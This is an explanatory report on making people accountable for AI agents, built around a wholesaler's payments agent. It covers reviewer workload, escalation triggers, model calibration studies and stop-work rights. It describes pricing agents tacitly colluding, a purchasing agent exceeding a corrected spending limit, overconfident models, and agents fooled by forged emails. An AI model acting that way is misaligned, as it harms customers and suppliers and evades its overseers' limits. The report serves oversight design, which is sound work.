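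The most useful proposal for overseers is a limit on workload. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the number of decisions each reviewer is given in a set period at what one person can properly handle. If the queue exceeds this limit, the organisation must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, withdraw its tools and reverse actions that have not yet taken effect.

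Suppose the wholesaler limited each clerk to 60 payments a day, the number they could check at six minutes each. Once the clerks had approved 120, the remaining 3,880 would wait, and the finance director would have to hire more clerks, accept the delay or decide which payments need no human check. The director has the power to make that decision. The clerks could then fairly answer for the payments they checked, but not for the others.

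The Berkeley profile asks users to review approval prompts and also to act as auditors who help improve oversight. A clerk with a few seconds for each payment cannot do the auditing, and she has little reason to report that she is reviewing the prompts badly.

So someone else should check the arrangement. NIST recommends that experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, take part in regular reviews. IMDA recommends auditing human approvals, but its example of dividing responsibilities among four groups does not include an independent reviewer.

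A small wholesaler might pay its outside accountant to act as reviewer for a few days a year. The reviewer should report to the board rather than to the finance director, who set the cash target that led the agent to pay the box maker late. In a council that pays housing benefit, a public auditor could take the role and close more of the public accountability gap, because the auditor could question officials in front of elected councillors.

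No role closes the culpability gap completely, but each one makes some excuses harder to use. A payments manager who has agreed to watch for fraud can no longer say that fraud was the developer's concern. If everyone does their job well and the agent still misreads an email, nobody will be to blame, but the supplier will know whom to contact.

### How precisely the frameworks name anyone

The frameworks agree that people remain accountable, that organisations should allocate roles clearly, and that someone must be able to stop an agent. When Singapore's government launched its framework, it emphasised that humans are "ultimately accountable" (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The recommendations vary a good deal in how precisely they specify which humans are accountable.

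NIST has also begun work on identity systems that would let a company prove which agent did what. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) reports that NIST proposed ten principles for these systems in October. Each agent would have its own identity, limited and temporary access, and a record of its actions that it could not alter.

| Guidance | Who answers for the agent, or whom its identity points to |
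|---|---|
| NIST's general framework | Executive leadership, with documented roles below it |
| NIST's identity principles | Whoever launched the agent |
| Berkeley profile | A person or a corporation |
| IMDA | A human user, a department or a supervising agent |
| Reid and colleagues | A named owner who oversees the agent |

The Berkeley profile's suggestion would let the wholesaler link the agent to the company itself, but the supplier would learn nothing new from that. IMDA's list allows a link from one agent to another. That may help engineers trace a fault, but an agent cannot answer to the supplier, so the chain must end with a person.

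A record of who launched an agent is useful evidence but a poor way to choose its owner. If a contractor set up the payments agent and then left, the record would be accurate, but the contractor could no longer change anything. An agent needs a new owner when the old one leaves.

### When the agent deals with another company

After naming people internally, the wholesaler still needs to settle how it should share responsibility with its developer, vendor or suppliers. IMDA advises organisations to clarify each party's obligations in contracts, ask for security features such as logs, and reconsider the project if gaps remain. The Berkeley profile divides duties among model developers, vendors, buyers and users.

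This advice is sound for a bank that can negotiate, but a wholesaler that buys a standard product usually has to accept the developer's terms, which may make the customer solely responsible for mistakes. The wholesaler can realistically only pick another supplier, restrict what the agent can do, or manage without it. IMDA suggests the first two, but neither framework can make a developer accept responsibility for problems only the developer can fix.

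The problem is worse when both sides use agents. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The agent negotiates with a seller's agent for several days, during which the company corrects the limit to $10,000. But the purchasing agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit.

Inside the buying company, the owner answers for the wrong limit, and the technical team answers for the agent's failure to check again. But the seller acted on what looked like a valid order. In this example, the buyer's practical remedy is the dispute process of the marketplace the agents used. Reid and colleagues suggest that such marketplaces should require both agents to confirm the terms before they commit, and should allow a cooling-off period.

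They also want organisations that share a marketplace to keep records that can be combined. Each company can usually see only its own agent's side of a conversation. Without a shared way to identify agents, and logs that the other party cannot secretly change, investigators may not be able to work out what happened. On the open internet, no single authority can require any of this.

Better records would not solve every case. In another of their examples, several retailers each tell an agent to maximise profit. Each agent notices that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, and they all end up charging high prices without communicating. This could happen even if every retailer had a diligent named owner for its agent who never asked for this outcome. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide who should be legally responsible for such harms.

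### A test of naming people in British banking

Britain has tried naming people on a large scale in finance. In 2013, a parliamentary commission on banking concluded that top bankers had avoided accountability by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in 2016 for banks, and by the end of 2019 it covered most other financial firms. For senior managers, it works like this:

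1. A regulator must approve each person before they take a senior management role.
2. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Banks and other large firms must also keep a map that shows how those responsibilities fit together.
3. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but only if the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

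Parliament originally required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but in 2016 it moved the burden of proof to the regulators. This protects managers who were careful but unlucky. It also makes cases harder for regulators to win, because much of the evidence about what a manager knew is inside the firm.

Public penalties have been rare. In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank. That case concerned his own conduct, so regulators could probably have brought it without a map of responsibilities.

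The case of Carlos Abarca is closer to the problem of agents. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB when it moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. A sister company had built the system and was running it. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed this supplier properly. A named person had to answer for work that another company did, although the fine came five years after the failure and was small compared with TSB's penalty of £48.65 million.

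The same authority evaluated the regime in 2020 and reported that most firms it surveyed thought it had improved behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms were describing their own conduct to their regulator. All British banks joined the regime on the same day, so there was no comparison group. In 2025 the government proposed changes to reduce its cost to firms. The regime shows that a country can require firms to name people without the system breaking down, but not how much misconduct this prevents.

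### Answering for the method or the result

Psychologists have tested accountability more directly, by telling some people that they will have to justify themselves. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, were less likely to be misled by the aid. This is the most relevant experiment for overseers, though the students had enough time to check their other instruments, and overseers may not have time for similar checks.

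Accountability doesn't always improve judgment. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it encourages careful thought only when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, who cares about accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. If they know that person's opinion, they tend to shift their own views towards it. Making a clerk more accountable to a supervisor who obviously wants an empty queue may therefore make the clerk less careful.

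Lerner and Tetlock also favoured process accountability, where people have to justify how they reached a decision, over outcome accountability, where only the result counts. A 2017 study by Welton Chang, Tetlock and others qualified this. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their results were more accurate than those who answered for their method, and the difference grew over time, but the second group was better at sharing knowledge that helped others.

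Forecasters in a tournament make many predictions and soon learn which were right. Similarly, the wholesaler makes thousands of payments a month and can count the late ones, so it could reasonably judge the payments manager by that number.

Misdirected payments are much rarer, so results are weaker evidence of how careful the manager was. Suppose a careful manager's agent misdirects one payment a year on average and a careless manager's agent misdirects three. If the errors are independent, the careful manager will have two or more in about 26% of years, and the careless one will have at most one in about 20%. A company that looked only at last year's losses would quite often punish the wrong person. For rare harms, it should ask whether the manager read the bank's warning, tested the agent against forged emails and removed permissions it did not need.

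### How far organisations have got

In a 2025 PwC survey cited by ITPro, 79% of 300 senior executives said their companies were adopting agents, but only 17% said their companies had fully adopted them in almost all their work. PwC did not ask whether each agent had an owner.

Elsayed and Jones address the question more directly, drawing on interviews with ten people who work on AI governance and a survey of 370 executives. Some companies had let staff create thousands of agents with tools that require little or no programming, without expanding their controls to match. Several interviewees feared that agents would keep giving themselves tasks with no clear human owner to stop them.

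Nearly all the interviewees agreed that a company must first list its agents and record who owns them, where they run and whether they are still active. NIST had recommended an inventory of AI systems in 2023, yet practitioners in 2026 still described it as the first step.

In the survey, 80.2% of executives rated automatic blocks on agents that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of records that trace an agent's reasoning. The 40% that Elsayed and Jones report for human oversight of important decisions counts only the highest rating, so it cannot be compared with the other two figures. All three figures measure what executives want, not how many companies have these controls.

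Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and most of the people ITPro quotes work for technology companies, so they have a commercial reason to describe agents as disorderly. Their account is still plausible because an employee can now create an agent in an afternoon, and few companies ask departing staff which agents they are leaving behind.

A list of owners is also of little use if one person owns too many agents. Reid and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 each. These were not company agents, but a manager listed as the owner of 88 agents would have the same difficulty as a clerk with 2,000 payments.

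### The strain of answering for work someone else does

A named owner remains accountable for work that continues after they go home. *When AI works, employees worry* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) surveyed 642 employees twice, seven weeks apart. All of them worked partly from home and used AI tools at least once a week.

People who could use AI at any time tended to depend more on delegating work to it. Those who depended on it more were more preoccupied with it outside working hours, thinking about its progress, worrying about the quality of its output, expecting errors and feeling a loss of control. They also dwelt more on work in general, found it harder to switch off and recovered less well. A preference for keeping work and home separate did not significantly change this pattern.

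The study relied on employees' own answers and did not assign anyone to use more AI, so it cannot show that delegation caused the strain. Anxious people might check both their AI tools and their email more often. The participants also used AI tools but were not official owners of agents. An owner could feel more strain, because an agent that pays suppliers overnight can do more damage than one that drafts a report.

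Some vigilance is desirable in someone who oversees payments, but an organisation can reduce the vigilance that comes from feeling powerless. The wholesaler could stop the agent from releasing payments when nobody is on duty, give the payments manager a deputy, and let both suspend the agent without asking permission. Without such powers, naming an owner may just move the worry from the company to one employee.

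### Does a named owner become a scapegoat?

A company could choose an owner just to have someone to dismiss when things go wrong. The owner would then be a moral crumple zone like the clerk, despite having a more senior title. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing company Basware told ITPro that "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". Under that principle, the clerk would not be held accountable, but a payments manager who owned the process in name would be, even with no say over the budget, the software or the cash target.

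The test for the clerk also applies to the manager, so an owner is a scapegoat if a competent person in the same position could not have prevented the harm. Companies should therefore list an owner's powers alongside their duties, and owners should keep a record of what they asked for. Suppose the payments manager asks for more clerks in May and the finance director refuses by email. If a forged request gets through in June because nobody had time to read it, the email shows that the director chose not to provide the extra clerks.

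The British regime also offers protection by naming senior people, who are more likely to have real power, and by excusing those who took reasonable steps. A company that named a junior employee and allowed no such defence would create the scapegoat that critics fear.

Giving an agent an owner also carries a less obvious risk, because everyone else may assume that the agent is the owner's problem. Bandura's account of displaced responsibility suggests that an IT employee who notices something odd might then say nothing. IMDA is therefore right to give ordinary users a duty to report faults promptly. The company should have the owner receive warnings, but expect others to look for them too.

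### Do clear roles turn into box-ticking?

A company can assign every role on paper without changing how anyone works. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) points out that general standards such as NIST's define what organisations should govern and monitor, but not where to check an approval threshold, how to block an unsafe action or what evidence would settle a dispute. The wholesaler could appoint an owner, an overseer and a reviewer, and its agent could still change bank details.

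NIST warns that the actions in its framework "do not constitute a checklist", but people can still use them as one, especially when a customer or insurer asks only whether the company follows the framework.

Measurements can help if they are hard to fake. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject an agent's proposals and how quickly they decide. Hvizdalova suspects that people who approve 99% of proposals are rubber-stamping them. But a high approval rate may only mean that the agent is good, and the threshold is easy to avoid. A clerk who reviews 2,000 payments a day could get below 99% by rejecting 21 sound ones.

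Reid and colleagues recommend more demanding tests. Besides planting known errors in the queue, the organisation can ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened in finished tasks, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. If nobody can reconstruct how the fraudster's account got into the supplier's record, the log is not good enough, even if it complies with the policy.

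Even good tests are useful only if people want to know the results. The people in charge of Robodebt and of OpenAI's tests continued despite warnings. The Berkeley profile would require an organisation to investigate why an agent was shut down and decide what to fix before restarting it. The wholesaler's auditor could have the right to see that investigation before the agent starts paying suppliers again.

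The owner's power to stop the agent also needs testing. ITPro recommends that companies find out how quickly they can withdraw an agent's authority. The auditor could ask the payments manager, without warning, to suspend the agent one afternoon. If the manager has to raise a ticket with IT and wait until the next morning, the manager cannot stop the agent promptly, and the company can fix this before anyone loses money.

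## When should an agent stop and pass a decision to a person?

The payments manager can suspend the agent only after somebody notices a problem, and the agent may be the only one to read a strange email. An escalation path is the set route by which an agent or employee passes a decision to someone with the authority to make it. The wholesaler needs one because its two clerks can properly check only 120 of the 4,000 daily payments, at six minutes each, and somebody has to choose which 120.

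### An escalation path step by step

Suppose the forged email arrives again, and this time the wholesaler has a path ready.

1. **Trigger.** The supplier's account number differs from the one the wholesaler last paid, so the payment stops and goes to a person. Separate software should make this comparison, because an agent that has accepted the email as genuine has nothing to report. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, also puts the trigger outside the agent, so that the agent cannot suppress it.
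2. **Information.** *Think Before You Act* (2026) recommends that an agent's message contain the action it intended, the rule that stopped it, and its reasoning about whether the action was allowed. The clerk also needs the email itself, the old account number, and the telephone number the wholesaler had on file before the email came. If she rings the number in the email, she will reach the fraudster.
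3. **Recipient.** A clerk can find out whether a supplier has changed banks. She cannot decide to pay the box maker 60 days late, so that question should go to the finance director.
4. **Time allowed.** The limit should depend on what a delay would cost. If the invoice is due on Friday, the clerk might have until noon on Thursday, which leaves a day for a deputy.
5. **No reply.** In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the agent waits until someone answers. That is the right default for a changed bank account, provided that the case moves to a deputy when the time runs out. It is the wrong default for a correct invoice and an unchanged account, because the box maker would then get its money late without anyone having chosen that. Treating silence as approval would be dangerous for the changed account, since the clerk's sick day would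 count as her consent.
6. **Record.** The log should show what triggered the case, what the clerk saw, what she decided and why. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, would also keep the agent's original goal, permissions and settings. They illustrate their framework with an email agent but have not tested it.

### Four kinds of trigger

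| Trigger | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Limiting the largest single loss | A fraudster can split £48,000 into 49 payments of about £980 |
| Reversibility | Stopping steps that nobody can undo | Money is hard to recover from a stranger's account, so it could send on all 4,000 payments |
| Novelty | Changed bank accounts, new suppliers and odd requests | A fraud that looks routine gets through |
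| The agent's own uncertainty | Ambiguous cases that no rule foresaw | The agent may be confident and wrong |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines three of these in one rule. The agent consults a person when its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit. At the wholesaler, the second condition would send the clerks more payments than they could check. The company can avoid this by making more payments reversible, for example by holding the first payment to a changed account for a day. It can also apply the cost limit to the total it pays an account in a month, so that fraudsters can't stay under the limit by splitting payments.

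*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a formula for how sure an agent should be before it acts alone. The agent should ask a person whenever its probability of being right is below 1 − c₁/c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the person's time and c₂ is the cost of acting wrongly. Suppose a six-minute check costs the wholesaler £2 in wages and a misdirected payment is lost completely. The agent should then pay £100 without asking only if it is at least 98% likely to be right, and £10,000 only if it is at least 99.98% likely to be right.

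The formula also supports the novelty trigger. If one in a hundred changes of bank details were fraudulent, checking a £1,000 payment to a changed account would save £10 on average and use £2 of a clerk's time. But the formula gives the lowest cost only if the agent's probabilities are accurate.

### Do agents know when they are unsure?

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in August 2026 on 300 questions that took several steps to research. At each step, the model estimated the probability that its final answer would be right. It answered 72% correctly but overestimated its chances at every step, by about 25 percentage points early in a task and 61 points late in a task, though only 13 estimates came from the late steps. An older, weaker model answered fewer questions correctly but estimated its chances more accurately.

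They also gave two small open models simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps. Each model's confidence in the step where it first went wrong averaged about 85%. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, was more confident about the tasks it failed than about those it completed. For both models, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than asking the model how confident it was. A company could therefore pass a task to a person once it has taken unusually many steps, without relying on the agent's confidence.

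Confidence is still useful for ranking cases. Gemini's estimates tended to be higher when it went on to succeed, and *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also concludes that such scores can rank cases but are not probabilities. The wholesaler's clerks could start with the cases the agent is least sure of, but a rule such as "ask if you are less than 99% sure" would mean little. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. An agent with this pattern would ask about simple invoices and go ahead with the difficult ones.

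Models also differ in how readily they pass a decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models cases that people had already decided, such as loan applications. Each model predicted the decision and was told how accurate a simple rule was for such cases. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini passed on half its cases when the rule's accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano still passed on half when it was 91%. If the wholesaler switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5-nano, its clerks' queue could grow several times longer even though nobody had changed the rule for passing cases on.

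These faults may be fixable. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake cost four times as much as asking, and let it reason for longer, it made the cheaper choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Training a small model on worked examples raised its rate to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up and its rate fell to about 84%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training on actual outcomes can make a weak agent's confidence a reliable early warning. A deployer should rely on the other three triggers until it has compared its agent's confidence with results on its own invoices.

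### The wholesaler's rule

The wholesaler makes 4,000 payments a day. Of these, 20 exceed £10,000 and 180 are between £1,000 and £10,000. Sixty of those 180 go to bank accounts the wholesaler has not paid before. The clerks have 720 minutes a day between them.

| Payments that go to a clerk | Cases a day | Minutes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All above £1,000 | 200 | 1,200 | Only 3.6 minutes for each |
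| All above £10,000 | 20 | 120 | Full checks, but nobody looks at mid-sized payments to new accounts |
| All above £10,000, and those above £1,000 to new accounts | 80 | 480 | Full checks, with 240 minutes left |

Under the first rule, a clerk would see the £48,000 payment but might not have time to ring the supplier. The third rule gives her that time and leaves enough to check 40 of the other 3,920 payments at random.

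Random checks are good at finding faults that repeat. Suppose a new version of the model confuses suppliers with similar names and misdirects 100 of the 3,920 payments. With 40 random checks, the clerks have about a 65% chance of finding at least one bad payment that day. If the fault continues, the chance rises to 87% by the second day and 96% by the third. But a single forged payment of £900 has only a 1% chance of being checked.

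The clerks have less time for random checks on busy days. If 100 cases meet the triggers, they can do only 20 random checks, and the chance of finding the fault falls to about 40%. If one clerk is ill on a day when 80 cases meet the triggers, the other can handle only 60, so 20 must wait. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mentions that OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, can adjust the thresholds of its customer service agents when staff are short. The wholesaler could do this too, but a person should approve and record each change. Otherwise protection would weaken on the busiest days without anyone having decided that it should.

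### Who answers for which payments

Under the third rule, the clerks answer for the 120 payments they check each day. A clerk who approves a changed account without ringing the supplier is to blame if the account belongs to a fraudster.

The finance director answers for the 3,880 payments that nobody checks, because she approved the rule that lets them through. If a £600 payment goes astray, she owes the supplier an explanation as well as the money. She is to blame only if the rule was careless or she ignored signs that it was failing.

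She should be cautious about good results. In a month of 20 working days, the clerks make 800 random checks. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.37% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or about 15 bad payments a day.

The record of the threshold therefore matters as much as the record of approvals. The first should show who set the threshold, which alternatives they rejected, how many clerks they assumed, and when they will review it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording each approval against a named person, so that an organisation can trace careless approvals. This is fair to the clerk only if the log also shows how many cases she had that day and how long she had for each.

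### Too many alarms

Hospitals have long dealt with systems that call for people too often. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the patient monitors on 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms. Many were silent messages, but 187 a day sounded at each bed, about one every eight minutes. Specialist nurses examined 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false.

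Staff who hear many false alarms respond to alarms more slowly or switch them off, which is known as alarm fatigue. According to *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related incidents between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal.

Whether people accept warnings may depend more on how many they receive than on how much work they have. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the electronic reminders that 112 clinicians received in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit, and those who received more repeats also accepted fewer. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders.

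However, people who reject most warnings may still be paying attention to them. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 warnings. Their most common reasons were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose, as the warning recommended.

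The wholesaler's rule would also produce mostly false alarms, because even if one of the 80 cases each day were a fraud, the other 79 would not be. The clerks can handle false alarms more easily than the nurses can, because checking these cases is their main work and doesn't interrupt patient care. The company can still reduce the number of questions they get by combining several about the same supplier. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* studies agents that can withdraw a question before it is answered, which would help when the agent has since found the missing order.

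An agent that asks fewer questions is not necessarily working better. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, report that fitting alarm limits to each patient cut unnecessary alarms by up to 43% in one study, but that total alarms rose in another. Few studies measured whether patients did better. The wholesaler should count both the questions its clerks are spared and the frauds and faults they catch.

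### Calling a person too late

A company that tries to spare its staff an AI agent's questions may involve them only after the damage is done. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied this at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao. In August 2024 its owner, Alibaba, randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries. Workers took over when software detected an annoyed customer or a problem beyond the agent's ability, or when they chose to. The table compares these chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

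| Why a person took over | Chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the agent | 4,879 | 19% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Annoyed customer | 954 | 41% longer | 6 percentage points more | 0.93 lower |
| Worker's own decision | 1,362 | 10% longer | 3 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
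| Nobody took over | 3,874 | 65% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |

In Alibaba's chats, the software usually detected annoyance late. Workers who took over at that point replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought they could no longer resolve the case. Alibaba did not randomise when people stepped in, so some of these chats may have been harder from the start. The results still suggest that a handover trigger should respond to the problem itself, before the person affected gets angry.

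The box maker's held-back payments never reach the clerks' queue, so they need a separate trigger on the day its invoice falls due, well before its owner rings to complain. Timing also affects responsibility, because a clerk who takes over a two-month-old dispute cannot fairly be held responsible for those two months.

### The right to stop work

Employees need their own way to escalate problems, because some problems match none of the agent's triggers for stopping. A clerk may notice that the suppliers who complain are all small firms, or someone in IT may see the agent using an old password.

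The offshore oil and gas industry offers a model. US federal regulations in the eCFR require operators to give everyone on site the authority to stop work, "without fear of reprisal", when they see an imminent danger of death, serious injury or serious environmental damage. Others must obey at once. Work resumes only when one designated person decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be in writing, so an identifiable person is responsible for the restart. OpenAI promised a clearer rule of this kind only after the attack on Hugging Face.

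Workers who have the right to stop unsafe work may not use it. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* reports a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a consulting firm. Nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, but more than 60% said they would not speak up if they saw something unsafe. Some feared punishment or hostility from colleagues. The firm's Michael Allen also blames the bystander effect, in which everyone assumes somebody else will act, which is similar to Bandura's diffusion of responsibility. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) cites research in which stop-work policies and assertiveness training did not necessarily address the most common influences on decisions to stop work.

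The wholesaler would need to adapt the model, because stopping every payment would harm suppliers. It could let any employee freeze changes to bank details while payments to established accounts continue. The payments manager could normally decide when to lift the freeze. If the concern is about the finance director's cash target, the decision should go to the independent reviewer instead.

Whoever receives a concern should reply in writing within a few days, and the company should log the reply with the agent's own escalations. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about testing months before the attack on Hugging Face. A log would have shown who read the warning and why they rejected it, though it would not have forced the executives to listen.

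The right to stop an agent should not become a reason to blame people who didn't use it. Eric Bertolet, a safety manager, warned in an interview with Safety+Health that it can be "an inappropriate shift of responsibility", because employers should not provide unsafe work. The wholesaler could not excuse a bad threshold by pointing out that any clerk could have frozen the agent.

### When the chain crosses company borders

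When several offshore facilities work together, American rules require the operator to identify one person with authority over the whole operation. Two companies whose agents trade with each other rarely have such a person. Suppose a supplier's agent sends new bank details to a wholesaler's agent, which asks for confirmation. If the supplier's agent confirms them, the change goes through without anyone at either company having seen it. The request for confirmation has to reach a named person at the supplier, through contact details that the companies exchanged beforehand.

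*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that each company's controls check every transaction independently, and that the system record any disagreement against the responsible party on each side. The companies still need a way to settle the disagreement. A simple rule would let either company stop a transaction until a person from each agrees to resume it. Their contract could set a time limit and decide who bears the cost of the delay.

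The same rule should apply at every link in a longer chain. If the wholesaler's agent buys through a marketplace's agent, which pays through a bank, the bank's fraud warning may reach the marketplace but not the wholesaler. Each contract should require the company that receives a warning to pass it to a person at the next company within a few hours. A wholesaler too small to negotiate such terms can still stop its own agent from acting on new bank details until a clerk has spoken to someone at the supplier.
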